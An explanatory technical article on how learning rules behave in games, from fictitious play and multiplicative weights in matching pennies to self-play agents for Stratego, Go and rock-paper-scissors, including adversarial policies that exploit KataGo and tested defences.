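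Outside zero-sum games, even the players' average play can fail to converge to an equilibrium. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a family of games with three actions per player in which fictitious play cycles forever. One version is rock-paper-scissors with 1 point for a win and 0 for a tie or a loss. Each run of repeated moves is longer than the last by a roughly constant factor, so the latest run always makes up a large share of the record and keeps moving the average. In *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, Ganzfried (2022) reproduced the cycle from Shapley's starting moves and reported that random starting strategies avoid the problem.

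### Replicator dynamics

Replicator dynamics come from evolutionary biology. The probability of an action grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the player's average payoff. If p is the matcher's probability of heads and q is the mismatcher's, then in matching pennies

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(4q − 2) and dq/dt = −q(1 − q)(4p − 2).

These equations keep the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) constant. The product is largest at the equilibrium, where it equals 0.0625. If the players start at p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, it stays at 0.06, and both probabilities swing between 0.4 and 0.6 forever, each averaging one half over a full cycle.

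Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer showed in 2002 that learning of this kind can be chaotic in rock-paper-scissors, meaning that tiny differences in the starting strategies grow until later play is unpredictable. They found chaos in a zero-sum version in which ties favour one player. Some starting strategies in that version still led to regular orbits, and all of them did when ties were worth nothing.

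### Multiplicative weights

Programs usually update in separate steps. The multiplicative weights rule multiplies each action's probability by exp(s × expected payoff) after every round, where s is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. It is the discrete counterpart of replicator dynamics. In matching pennies the update is simplest in terms of log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)):

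- the matcher's log-odds rise by s(4q − 2);
- the mismatcher's log-odds fall by s(4p − 2).

Both players see the expected payoff of each action against the opponent's current probabilities, so the updates involve no randomness. In this example, s = 0.5 and the players start from p = 0.6 and q = 0.5. In the first update, p stays the same because heads and tails have equal expected payoffs for the matcher, while the mismatcher's log-odds fall by 0.2, so q drops to 0.45. Heads now has the lower expected payoff for the matcher, and in the next update p drops to 0.576 and q to 0.401. The table follows the two players for 100 rounds. The rows for rounds 8 to 69 show where p changes direction.

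| Round | Matcher: heads | Mismatcher: heads | Matcher's average so far | Mismatcher's average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| 8 | 29.7% | 51.0% | 47.2% | 42.2% |
| 16 | 85.3% | 36.2% | 54.0% | 53.4% |
| 24 | 3.9% | 55.8% | 47.6% | 42.7% |
| 35 | 99.3% | 49.7% | 51.4% | 56.6% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 53.6% | 48.9% | 42.7% |
| 69 | 99.99% | 41.2% | 51.0% | 56.1% |
| 100 | 1.3% | 99.98% | 45.2% | 48.1% |

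By round 35 the matcher is almost certain to play heads, and an opponent who knew this could win nearly every point, but from round 8 onwards both averages stay within 8 percentage points of one half. Under the update rule, the total change in the matcher's log-odds over T rounds equals 4sT times the gap between the mismatcher's average and one half. The averages therefore approach one half as long as the log-odds grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Here the swings get wider but also take longer, and if they continued at the same pace, both averages would be within about 2 percentage points of one half after 1,000 rounds.

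The players spiral outward because they update in separate steps. Each update moves them in a straight line in the direction the replicator orbit is heading at that moment, and because the orbit curves inward, they end up slightly outside it. Close to the equilibrium, their distance from it grows by a factor of about √(1 + s²) per round, where s is the step size. This is an increase of about 12 percent per round for s = 0.5 and 0.5 percent for s = 0.1, so a smaller step slows the spiral but does not stop it.

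Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that this movement away from equilibrium happens in general when the equilibrium mixes all the actions. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) extended the result to some games with more than two players in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*. They showed that within any fixed distance of the equilibrium, the strategies move away at a geometric rate, as they do at the start of the example.

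### Why the no-regret guarantee covers only average play

The averages in the example behave well because of the link between regret and exploitability described earlier, which takes only a few lines to prove. Let x̄ and ȳ be the average strategies of the matcher and mismatcher over T rounds, and let W be the matcher's total expected winnings. Expected payoffs are linear in the opponent's probabilities, so a fixed action earns the same total against the sequence of strategies as it would earn against their average in every round. This gives

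matcher's regret = T × (best payoff against ȳ) − W

mismatcher's regret = W − T × (matcher's worst payoff with x̄).

Adding the two lines cancels W and leaves T times the gap between the best payoff against ȳ and the worst payoff with x̄. This gap is the sum of the two average strategies' exploitabilities. The strategies of individual rounds no longer appear in the calculation, so low regret doesn't limit how far they can swing. After 100 rounds of the example, the exploitabilities of the two averages add up to 0.13, while those of the strategies in use add up to 1.97 out of a possible 2.

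For multiplicative weights with step size s, d actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, regret after T rounds is at most (ln d)/s + sT/2, whatever the opponent does. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, a fixed step of about 0.012 minimizes this bound and keeps average regret below 0.012 points a round. The bound is weak for larger fixed steps, but the averages may still do well in self-play. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) shows this for a related method, gradient descent, in zero-sum games with two actions per player.

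The guarantee extends to networks of zero-sum games. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the example of three players who each choose one move and use it in rock-paper-scissors against both of the others. In general games, low regret leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Such a pattern need not resemble a Nash equilibrium.

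### Softmax Q-learning

A Q-learner estimates the reward from each action and chooses with a softmax rule. The reward-learning part of the model of the mice's choices works similarly. The learning rate α sets how fast the estimates change, and a higher temperature τ makes the choices more random.

Two such learners can settle where each player's probabilities are the softmax response to the other's. Economists call this a quantal response equilibrium. In matching pennies it is half and half at every temperature, but in most games it differs from the Nash equilibrium. An example is Pursue-Evade, a zero-sum game in which Row wins these amounts from Column:

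| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Row: Right** | 0 | 2 |

In the Nash equilibrium, both players choose Left two-thirds of the time. At a temperature of 1, softmax learners would settle with Row choosing Left 48 percent of the time and Column 64 percent. Row's strategy would then be exploitable by 0.19 points a round. At a temperature of 0.1, Row would choose Left 64 percent of the time and Column 69 percent, and Row's exploitability would fall to 0.03 points.

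*Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2024) explains that some gap generally remains at any positive temperature because softmax gives every action a positive probability, including any that a Nash equilibrium never uses.

The convergence result in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) has three conditions:

- The game is zero-sum, or a weighted network of such games. Quantal response equilibria exist in every game, but the proof that learners reach one needs this structure.
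- Every player keeps exploring at a fixed positive rate. With no exploration, the equations become replicator dynamics and the orbits return.
- Learning runs in continuous time, which approximates programs that update in very small steps.

The last condition matters in practice. Suppose two Q-learners in matching pennies update both estimates every round, using expected payoffs. Each round then shrinks their log-odds by a fraction α and adds (α/τ)(4q − 2) for the matcher, with the corresponding change for the mismatcher. Near the equilibrium this spirals inward only if

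α < 2τ²/(1 + τ²).

Learners who explore less must learn more slowly, or their play spirals outward as it does under multiplicative weights. At a temperature of 1, any learning rate below 1 is slow enough, but at a temperature of 0.1, where learners explore less, the rate must be below about 0.02. Learners who see only the payoff of the move they made also face random noise, so their probabilities of choosing each move keep fluctuating.

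### What learning rules cannot guarantee

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no "uncoupled" learning rule of a certain type can reach equilibrium in every game. A rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustments don't depend on the other players' payoffs. The theorem covers deterministic rules that run in continuous time and respond only to the current strategies. For any such rule, play fails to converge in some games, including some with a single equilibrium. One set of counterexamples has three players with two actions each.

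In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) drop the uncoupled condition, so players may know each other's payoffs. They describe a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop, and prove that no deterministic, memoryless rule leads from every starting point to exactly this set. They also present a family of games in which no such rule leads from every starting point to exactly the set of approximate equilibria, even if an equilibrium counts as approximate when each player could gain up to about 0.09 by changing strategy, with payoffs ranging from 0 to 1.

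Neither theorem rules out convergence by rules that use randomness or memory. Milionis and colleagues point out that a random rule studied by Hart and Mas-Colell in 2006 converges to approximate equilibria. Other results from that period show that no simple rule can make players' actual moves settle on a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomizes, in every game that has one. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that with enough players, a simple rule succeeds in all but a tiny fraction of those games.

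*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) explains two limits on the Milionis theorem. For exact equilibria, the theorem requires a degenerate game, meaning one with numerical coincidences that almost no games have. It also uses a demanding definition of convergence, which treats all connected equilibria alike. Under a weaker definition, the trivial rule of picking an equilibrium and moving straight towards it succeeds in every game.

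That rule requires a player to find the equilibrium first, and computer scientists believe that no fast method can do this in all games. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that computation is the real obstacle, and that if some rule reached equilibrium in every game with steps that were quick to compute, there would also be a fast general method for finding equilibria. They proved versions of this for particular families of rules, but the full conjecture remains open. None of these results rules out convergence in two-player zero-sum games.

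### Making the current policy converge

A small change to multiplicative weights turns the outward spiral inward. The optimistic version counts the latest payoffs twice and subtracts the payoffs from the round before. For the matcher,

new log-odds = old log-odds + s[2(4q − 2) − (4q′ − 2)],

where q′ is the mismatcher's probability in the previous round. The expression in square brackets is a forecast: the latest payoff difference plus its most recent change. The player therefore responds to where the opponent seems to be going. This approximates a step that uses the direction of the orbit at the end of the move instead of the beginning, and such a step lands inside the orbit.

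With the same start and step, both optimistic players choose heads with a probability within 1 percentage point of 50 percent in round 16. Under the plain rule, the matcher chooses heads with 85 percent probability in that round. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that the current strategies converge under the optimistic rule in zero-sum games with a single equilibrium. Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, removed the single-equilibrium condition, using a key argument found with help from ChatGPT. The proof requires a small enough step, below 1/3 in matching pennies, but the example converges with a larger one.

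Convergence can still be very slow. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) compares matching pennies with a game whose equilibrium probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. After 1,500 rounds with a step size of 0.2, the players had made far less progress in the second game. When a probability is close to 0 or 1, even a large change in log-odds hardly moves it, so the correction in each round is tiny. If the smallest equilibrium probability is δ, the guaranteed speed shrinks roughly like e^(−1/δ). For any number of rounds, there is a game with two actions per player in which the strategies are still far from equilibrium at the end.

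Regularization is another way to make current policies converge. It adds a penalty for moving away from random play, which pulls the log-odds towards zero as a softmax temperature does. The players settle quickly, but at the equilibrium of the altered game, so the penalty has to be small or shrink over time. Cai and colleagues note that a penalty chosen for a known number of rounds gives a good final strategy but no guarantee for earlier rounds. Shrinking the penalty gradually gives a guarantee for every round, but convergence is slower. Developers of large game-playing networks use both optimism and regularization.

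Cai and colleagues give a method for turning a learning rule whose average strategies converge into one whose current strategies converge. Each player runs a learner internally and plays the running average of that learner's strategies. If both players do this, each can work out what the internal learners would have earned against each other, because payoffs are linear.

The speed of the best methods depends on what players see after each round. The guarantees below apply to every zero-sum game with d actions per player. The last column gives the number of rounds needed for the two players' exploitabilities to add up to 0.01 when d = 2. These figures leave out constants and some logarithmic factors, so only their orders of magnitude are meaningful.

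| What each player sees | Total exploitability after t rounds | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff of every action | (log d)/t | About 70 |
| Payoff received and opponent's move | √(d/t) | 20,000 |
| Payoff received only | t^(−1/4) | 100 million |

The first rate comes from Cai and colleagues (2025). The second comes from Zhang's *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026), which shows that no method can do substantially better with this information. In *The Harder Path* (2026), Fiegel, Menard and colleagues proved that the third is the best possible for players who see only their own payoffs and don't communicate. Average play can reach the faster t^(−1/2) rate under the same conditions, so players who want every strategy they use to be hard to exploit must learn much more slowly. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit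 feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) points out that one of the two methods in *The Harder Path* relied on some coordination and that the other worked only near a preset number of rounds. It proposes a method intended to avoid both limitations.

Some methods converge faster still in particular games, with the distance to equilibrium falling by at least a fixed percentage each round. This is called linear, or geometric, convergence. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove it for optimistic learning in harmonic games with any number of players. In a harmonic game, the gains and losses that players could get by changing only their own move cancel out at every outcome, once suitably weighted. A two-player zero-sum game is harmonic if it has an equilibrium that uses every action. The guaranteed percentage depends on the game and can be extremely small. According to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence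 Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, nobody knows whether a geometric rate that depends only on the number of actions is possible.

These theorems assume that both players follow the prescribed rule. An opponent who departs from it may be able to steer the learner.

### Learning rules against people

Economists also use learning rules as models of people, and experiments can test the rules by having them play against people. Fictitious play does badly against people. *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2008) reviews three earlier studies in which people faced versions of it. In one, by David Messick in 1967, people earned substantially more than the value of the game, and even more when the program remembered only the last five rounds. One would expect this from the long runs in matching pennies.

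Shachat and Swarthout tested two rules that avoid such obvious runs by choosing probabilistically. In Ido Erev and Alvin Roth's reinforcement model, each action has a score that fades over time and rises with its payoffs, and a player chooses each action with probability proportional to its score. Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho's experience-weighted attraction also credits unchosen actions for what they would have earned, and uses a softmax rule to turn scores into choice probabilities.

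The experimenters first fitted the learning rules to games between people. New pairs of participants then played each other for 23 rounds before the experimenters secretly replaced each person's opponent with a program. The two games were Pursue-Evade and Gamble-Safe. In Gamble-Safe, each player could take a guaranteed payoff of 1 or gamble on getting 2 or 0. In equilibrium, both players gamble half the time.

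In all six combinations of game, role and program, the more a person departed from equilibrium, the more the program tended to favour its best response to that person's play. The relationship was statistically significant in four of the six. For the reinforcement program in Gamble-Safe, the correlations with the person's choices were 0.93 in one role and −0.98 in the other. Pairs of people showed no significant correlation of this kind.

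Yet the programs earned no more than people did in the same roles. The table shows average earnings per round against human opponents, and an asterisk marks a program that earned significantly less than people.

| Game and role | People | Reinforcement | Experience-weighted attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue-Evade, Row | 0.671 | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| Pursue-Evade, Column | −0.671 | −0.683 | −0.721* |
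| Gamble-Safe, Row | 0.989 | 0.898* | Not tested |
| Gamble-Safe, Column | 1.078 | 1.079 | Not tested |

The programs responded too weakly to their opponents' play. When one person in Gamble-Safe took the safe payoff every time, the reinforcement program chose its best response in only about 70 percent of rounds. In Pursue-Evade, the people playing Row chose Left less than two-thirds of the time, so Column should always have chosen Left. Experience-weighted attraction usually chose Left between half and two-thirds of the time. Against a Row player who chooses Left 60 percent of the time, a Column player who does so 55 percent of the time loses 0.69 a round. Equilibrium play would lose 0.67 and the best response 0.60. The program shifted toward Left from an even split, but not far enough to match the equilibrium strategy.

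People seem to change their play more abruptly than the fitted programs, which adjust their probabilities slowly. In an earlier experiment with the game Pursue-Evade, Shachat and Swarthout had people play against programs with fixed mixed strategies. People began to exploit a program only when its strategy was more than about 15 percentage points from equilibrium, but many of them then switched entirely to the best response. In other experiments, players asked to predict what their opponent would do changed their predictions sharply from round to round, and were often nearly certain about the next move. When the fitted programs played each other in simulations, they reproduced people's average choices fairly well but varied much less from pair to pair.

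## Deep reinforcement-learning agents: strong play and remaining weaknesses

A learning rule that stores one number per action works in matching pennies but not in Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identities of their pieces and can arrange them in more than 10³³ ways. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the stored numbers with a neural network that computes a probability for each action from what the player observes. These agents have beaten the best human players of several games, but many of them lose to opponents trained only to find their mistakes, including some opponents too weak to beat an amateur.

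### How self-play can go in circles

In self-play, an agent learns from games against copies of itself. With a policy-gradient method, the agent plays a batch of games, and training then adjusts its network to make actions that did better than expected more likely. Suppose an agent for rock-paper-scissors plays rock too often. Paper then earns the most against its copy, so training makes paper more likely. Once paper is the most common move, scissors earns the most, and later rock does again.

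Each version beats the one before it, so a developer who compares new versions only with old ones sees steady progress. The simplest policy-gradient updates are closely related to the multiplicative weights rule and can spiral away from equilibrium in the same way. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, warn that when players move simultaneously or hide information, plain self-play can produce a policy that is as exploitable as possible. Some methods that learn only the value of each action, and then pick the best one, can't represent a mixed strategy.

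### Training against a population

One remedy is to train an agent against its earlier versions as well as its latest one. The agent then can't safely drop a defence when the latest version stops using the matching attack, because earlier versions may still use it. Neural fictitious self-play applies this idea by training a network against the average of past policies.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) choose the mixture of past policies more carefully. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, describe the loop:

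1. Play the stored policies against each other and record the average payoffs.
2. Treat the choice of a stored policy as a single move, and find the equilibrium of that smaller game.
3. Train a new policy against an opponent who draws from the equilibrium mixture.
4. Store the new policy and start again.

In rock-paper-scissors, the loop might start with a policy that always plays rock. The first new policy always plays paper. The equilibrium between these two is to always play paper, so the next policy plays scissors. The equilibrium now mixes all three equally, and no new policy can beat that mix on average. An agent trained only against its latest version would have gone back to rock after scissors.

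In this example, the mixture stays fully exploitable until it includes the third policy. Larger games may need a great many policies, each requiring a complete training run. Rudolph and colleagues consider this the main weakness of the approach.

DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar, published in 2019, was trained using a league of agents. Its main agents played against past versions of themselves and against "exploiters". Some exploiters were trained only to beat the current main agents, and others were trained to find weaknesses shared by the whole league.

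### Regret at every decision, and a pull towards a reference policy

Counterfactual regret minimization also uses self-play, but the agent learns from regret, which measures how much better it could have done by acting differently. It applies a separate regret-minimizing rule at every information state, meaning everything a player has seen up to a given decision. It weights each result by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring the game to that point if the player tried to reach it. Keeping regret low at every decision keeps it low over the whole game, so the average strategies approach equilibrium. Programs based on this method have beaten professional poker players.

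The method is harder to combine with neural networks because its guarantee covers the average strategy, while training produces only the latest one. Estimates from sampled games are also noisy, because if sampling reaches a line of play once in a thousand games, a standard correction counts that game a thousand times. Rudolph and colleagues note that a newer version called ESCHER avoids this correction but has to explore with uniformly random moves, which makes it hard to reach the situations that matter.

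Regularization changes the reward instead. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, a Stratego program that repeats three steps. It modifies the game's rewards using a reference policy, learns until its policy settles in the modified game, and makes the resulting policy the new reference. Modifying the rewards stops the policy from cycling, and updating the reference keeps the agent from settling permanently at the equilibrium of a modified game instead of the original one.

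Magnetic mirror descent puts the same idea into one update. The new policy π is the one that maximizes

expected payoff − α × KL(π, reference) − (1/η) × KL(π, current policy),

where KL is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The temperature α sets how strongly the reference attracts the policy, and η sets the size of the step. In matching pennies, with half and half as the reference, the matcher's update becomes

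new log-odds = [old log-odds + η(4q − 2)] / (1 + αη),

where q is the mismatcher's probability of heads. When α is zero, this is the multiplicative weights rule, which spirals outward. Near the equilibrium, the update spirals inward if η is below 2α/(1 − α²), for any α below 1. At α = 0.1 the step therefore has to be smaller than about 0.2. A weaker pull needs smaller steps, as it did for the softmax Q-learners.

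In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) proved that a policy-gradient method in self-play approaches a regularized equilibrium in two-player zero-sum sequential games with hidden information. The proof applies to the best policy reached during training, so it doesn't guarantee that the final policy is equally good.

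### Measuring exploitability exactly and by attack

In a small or medium-sized game, a program can compute exploitability exactly by going through the full game tree, as *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does. The program keeps the agent's policy fixed and works backwards from the end of the game. The opponent has to choose the same action in all situations that look identical to them, so at each of the opponent's decisions, the program uses the agent's policy to calculate how likely each of these situations is and selects the action with the highest average payoff.

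In large games, researchers estimate an agent's exploitability by freezing the agent and training an attacker against it. The result is only a lower bound, because the best response may win more than the attacker does. If the attacker wins an average of 0.3 points a game beyond the value of the game, the agent's exploitability is at least 0.3. If the attacker wins nothing beyond that value, the agent may be close to equilibrium, or the attacker may have had too little training, too small a network or a poor way of exploring. Timbers and colleagues checked their version of the method on small games, where the trained attacker's result approached the exact figure.

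In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), trained attackers earned about 1.0 units a round against an early version of a program for liar's poker, a bluffing game, but only about 0.25 against later versions. Training probably removed some weaknesses, but the attackers used a small network and may have missed others. The result in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is easier to interpret. A trained exploiter came to win more than half its games against policies from every baseline method in the comparison, so none of those policies was an equilibrium.

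### A large comparison with exact measurements

Rudolph and colleagues wrote fast programs to calculate exact exploitability in five games. They wanted to test whether ordinary policy gradients fail in games with hidden information, as many researchers had assumed for years. Those researchers had used policy gradients mainly as weak baselines.

| Game | Game states | Information states | Value to the first player |
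|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice, two five-sided dice each | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark Hex, 3×3 board | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3×3 board | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In the dark and phantom games, players can't see each other's moves. A player who tries to take an occupied cell must choose again in the ordinary versions, but loses the turn in the abrupt ones. In Leduc poker, an agent can meet every situation many times and learn it precisely. The dark and phantom games are much larger, so an agent has to play well in situations it has rarely or never seen.

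The comparison covered seven algorithms. Three were general policy-gradient methods: magnetic mirror descent, the widely used proximal policy optimization (PPO) and a variant called PPG. The others were neural fictitious self-play, PSRO, ESCHER and the method behind DeepNash. For each algorithm and game, the researchers tried 50 sets of training parameters three times each, then ran the best five sets ten more times each. They did 7,000 runs in total, each 10 million steps long.

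The three general methods had the lowest exploitability and performed about equally well. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. PSRO was uncompetitive in most, though it sometimes found an exact equilibrium in Dark Hex. Neural fictitious self-play and DeepNash's method matched the general methods in a few cases but usually did worse. The agents ranked similarly when they played each other directly.

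Rudolph and colleagues suggest that PPO had looked weak because earlier studies tuned it poorly, and in particular rewarded randomness too little. Games with hidden information need a larger bonus for random choices than single-agent problems do. On this account, the general methods succeed because they already contain the two parts that stabilize magnetic mirror descent, a pull towards randomness and a limit on the size of each step.

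The comparison doesn't settle which approach is best in general. Four of the five games are similar to each other, and the tests used the original versions of PSRO and neural fictitious self-play, although dozens of variants exist. All the algorithms also still seemed to be improving at 10 million steps. Rudolph and colleagues had predicted the outcome, so they published every tuning run to let others check whether they had treated the competing methods fairly.

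### Stratego and Generals.io

Four of the researchers behind that comparison later built Ataraxos, a Stratego program that Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. DeepNash had reached the level of human experts in 2022, but not that of the very best players. Ataraxos trained for a week on 16 graphics processors, at about one five-hundredth of DeepNash's computing cost.

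Ataraxos's training starts with strong regularization and large updates, and gradually reduces both. Sokota and colleagues found that when the regularization weakened too fast, the agent improved quickly at first, but then its choices lost their randomness. It stopped improving and often became easy to exploit. Ataraxos also searches during a match. A second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out candidate moves for many of these predictions. It then makes one more regularized update to its policy for the current move.

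Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1. Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. The match was therefore a modest test of exploitability as well as of strength. But a trained attacker can play millions of games, so 20 games against one person can't show how much such an attacker would win.

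Plain policy gradients have also worked in Generals.io, a real-time strategy game in which players see only part of the map. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for seven days on four graphics processors, rewarding it only for wins and losses. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. An agent can therefore become superhuman without training against a population of opponents, although these scores measure only how well it plays against people.

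### Trained agents against the contest programs

Rock-paper-scissors is a harder test in one respect, because equilibrium play is trivial and only breaks even on average. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) uses 43 programs from Billings's contests to test whether agents can exploit weak opponents without becoming exploitable themselves. The simplest programs always play rock or follow the digits of pi. The strongest are the two contest winners, Iocaine Powder and Greenberg.

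An agent plays matches of 1,000 rounds against each of the 43 programs. The benchmark takes the agent's average winnings over all of them and subtracts its average loss to the program that does best against it. The table includes later results from Hennes and colleagues, who used the same programs.

| Player | Average winnings per match | Loss to its worst opponent | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
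| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.7 | 284.5 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| PopRL, trained partly on the 43 programs | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| Chinchilla, a language model from 2022 | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Regret minimizer with simple history rules | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
| Programs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro (2026) | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| Q-learning, remembering ten rounds | −0.5 | 8.6 | −9.1 |
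| Random play | 0.0 | 9.3 | −9.3 |
| PSRO with deep reinforcement learning (2026) | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |
| Q-learning, remembering one round | −531.3 | 994.5 | −1,525.8 |

Random play appears to lose 9 points only because the score uses the largest of 43 noisy averages. Q-learning with a memory of ten rounds does no better than random play. Ten rounds have about 3.5 billion possible histories, so the learner has probably never seen most of the ones it meets. With a memory of one round, it learns definite habits, and at least one program wins nearly every round against it. DeepNash's method was hard to exploit but didn't exploit its opponents, and it also scored slightly below random play, with a combined score between −50 and −25.

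The regret minimizer did much better because it keeps learning during each match. It chooses among the three moves and six rules, such as copying the opponent's last move or playing the move that beats it, and favours whatever has worked recently. It didn't need to train on the contest programs.

PopRL came closest to the contest winners. It trains partly against a copy of itself and partly against randomly chosen contest programs, and it also learns to identify its opponent. Its score overstates how well it would do against unfamiliar programs, because it was tested against the same programs it trained on. A related agent averaged 220 points a match against programs from its training, but only 120 to 130 against new ones.

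Hennes and colleagues kept the PSRO loop but had a language model write each new policy as a computer program. Their best single program combined 32 predictors and won an average of 238 points a match, which would have placed it between second and third. A more thorough search for best responses cut the worst loss to 25 points but also cut average winnings to 50. PSRO drops weak opponents from its mixture as stronger ones appear, so new policies gain less and less from exploiting them. No trained agent in either study's comparison reached the combined score of Greenberg, which dates from 2000.

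The loss column gives only a lower bound on how much a program can lose. Lanctot and colleagues trained eight exploiters against each contest program. The strongest exploiter won an average of 420 points a match, compared with 316 for the best of the other contest programs.

### Opponents trained to make an agent fail

In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play. In one game, a runner had to get past a blocker. The attacking blocker learned to collapse on the ground in strange poses without touching the runner, and the runner often fell over too. The runner did far better when the researchers hid the blocker's position from it. The attacker won by creating observations unlike those the runner's network had trained on. These robots moved less well than people do, so stronger agents might not have had this weakness.

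Go provided a better test. Players take turns placing stones, and they capture a connected group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. Go programs combine a network with a search, and the number of "visits" measures how much they search before each move. Timbers and colleagues' attacker won 90 percent of games against a copy of AlphaZero playing without search, and 65 percent when the copy used 800 visits.

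In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker program to beat KataGo, the strongest public Go program. The attacker could query KataGo's network but not look inside it. It played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would not learn to imitate KataGo. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions and moved to stronger ones as it began to win.

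The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent as much computing power as KataGo's training used. The researchers then blocked this tactic and trained another attacker. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late. The attack won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already well beyond human strength, and 72 percent at 10 million visits.

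Amateurs can beat both attackers, even though the attackers beat KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. Some researchers had argued that such circular results mostly disappear at high levels of skill in games like Go, which would make self-play safe for strong programs.

A win rate against strong players is an average over the situations those players create. If one kind of opponent appears in one game out of a thousand, losing every game to it lowers the average by at most 0.1 percentage points. Self-play also gives a network little practice in positions that its copies avoid. An opponent that specializes in beating the agent can aim for those positions, and can return to them in every game if the agent's policy is frozen, so the agent's average win rate doesn't limit how often this opponent will win.

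Strong agents in other games can also be exploited. In competitive Pokémon battles, *VGC-Bench* (2025) reports that trained exploiters won about 100 percent of games against each of its four top-rated agents. The best of those agents had won games against a player who had qualified for the world championships. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026), card-game agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against a trained attacker. The size of that difference is uncertain because it comes from one training run per agent.

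KataGo misjudges a type of position, which is a different weakness from a predictable habit in matching pennies. Go has no hidden information, so perfect play doesn't require randomness, and being predictable is not in itself a weakness. Making KataGo's moves more random would not correct its misjudgement of these dangerous positions.

### Three defences in Go

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to repair the weakness. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of training games from hand-made examples of the ring attack. The second was to alternate, for nine rounds, between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. The third was to replace KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with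 a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

The original attack hardly worked against any of the three. New attackers did much better, as the table shows. The 27 percent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

| Defended program | Attack | Visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
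| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

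The gift attack, which was new, led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions prevented it from recapturing. The other attacks were variants of the ring, with different shapes or different stones inside. People find these variants about equally easy to handle, but a network that had learned to stop one could still lose to another.

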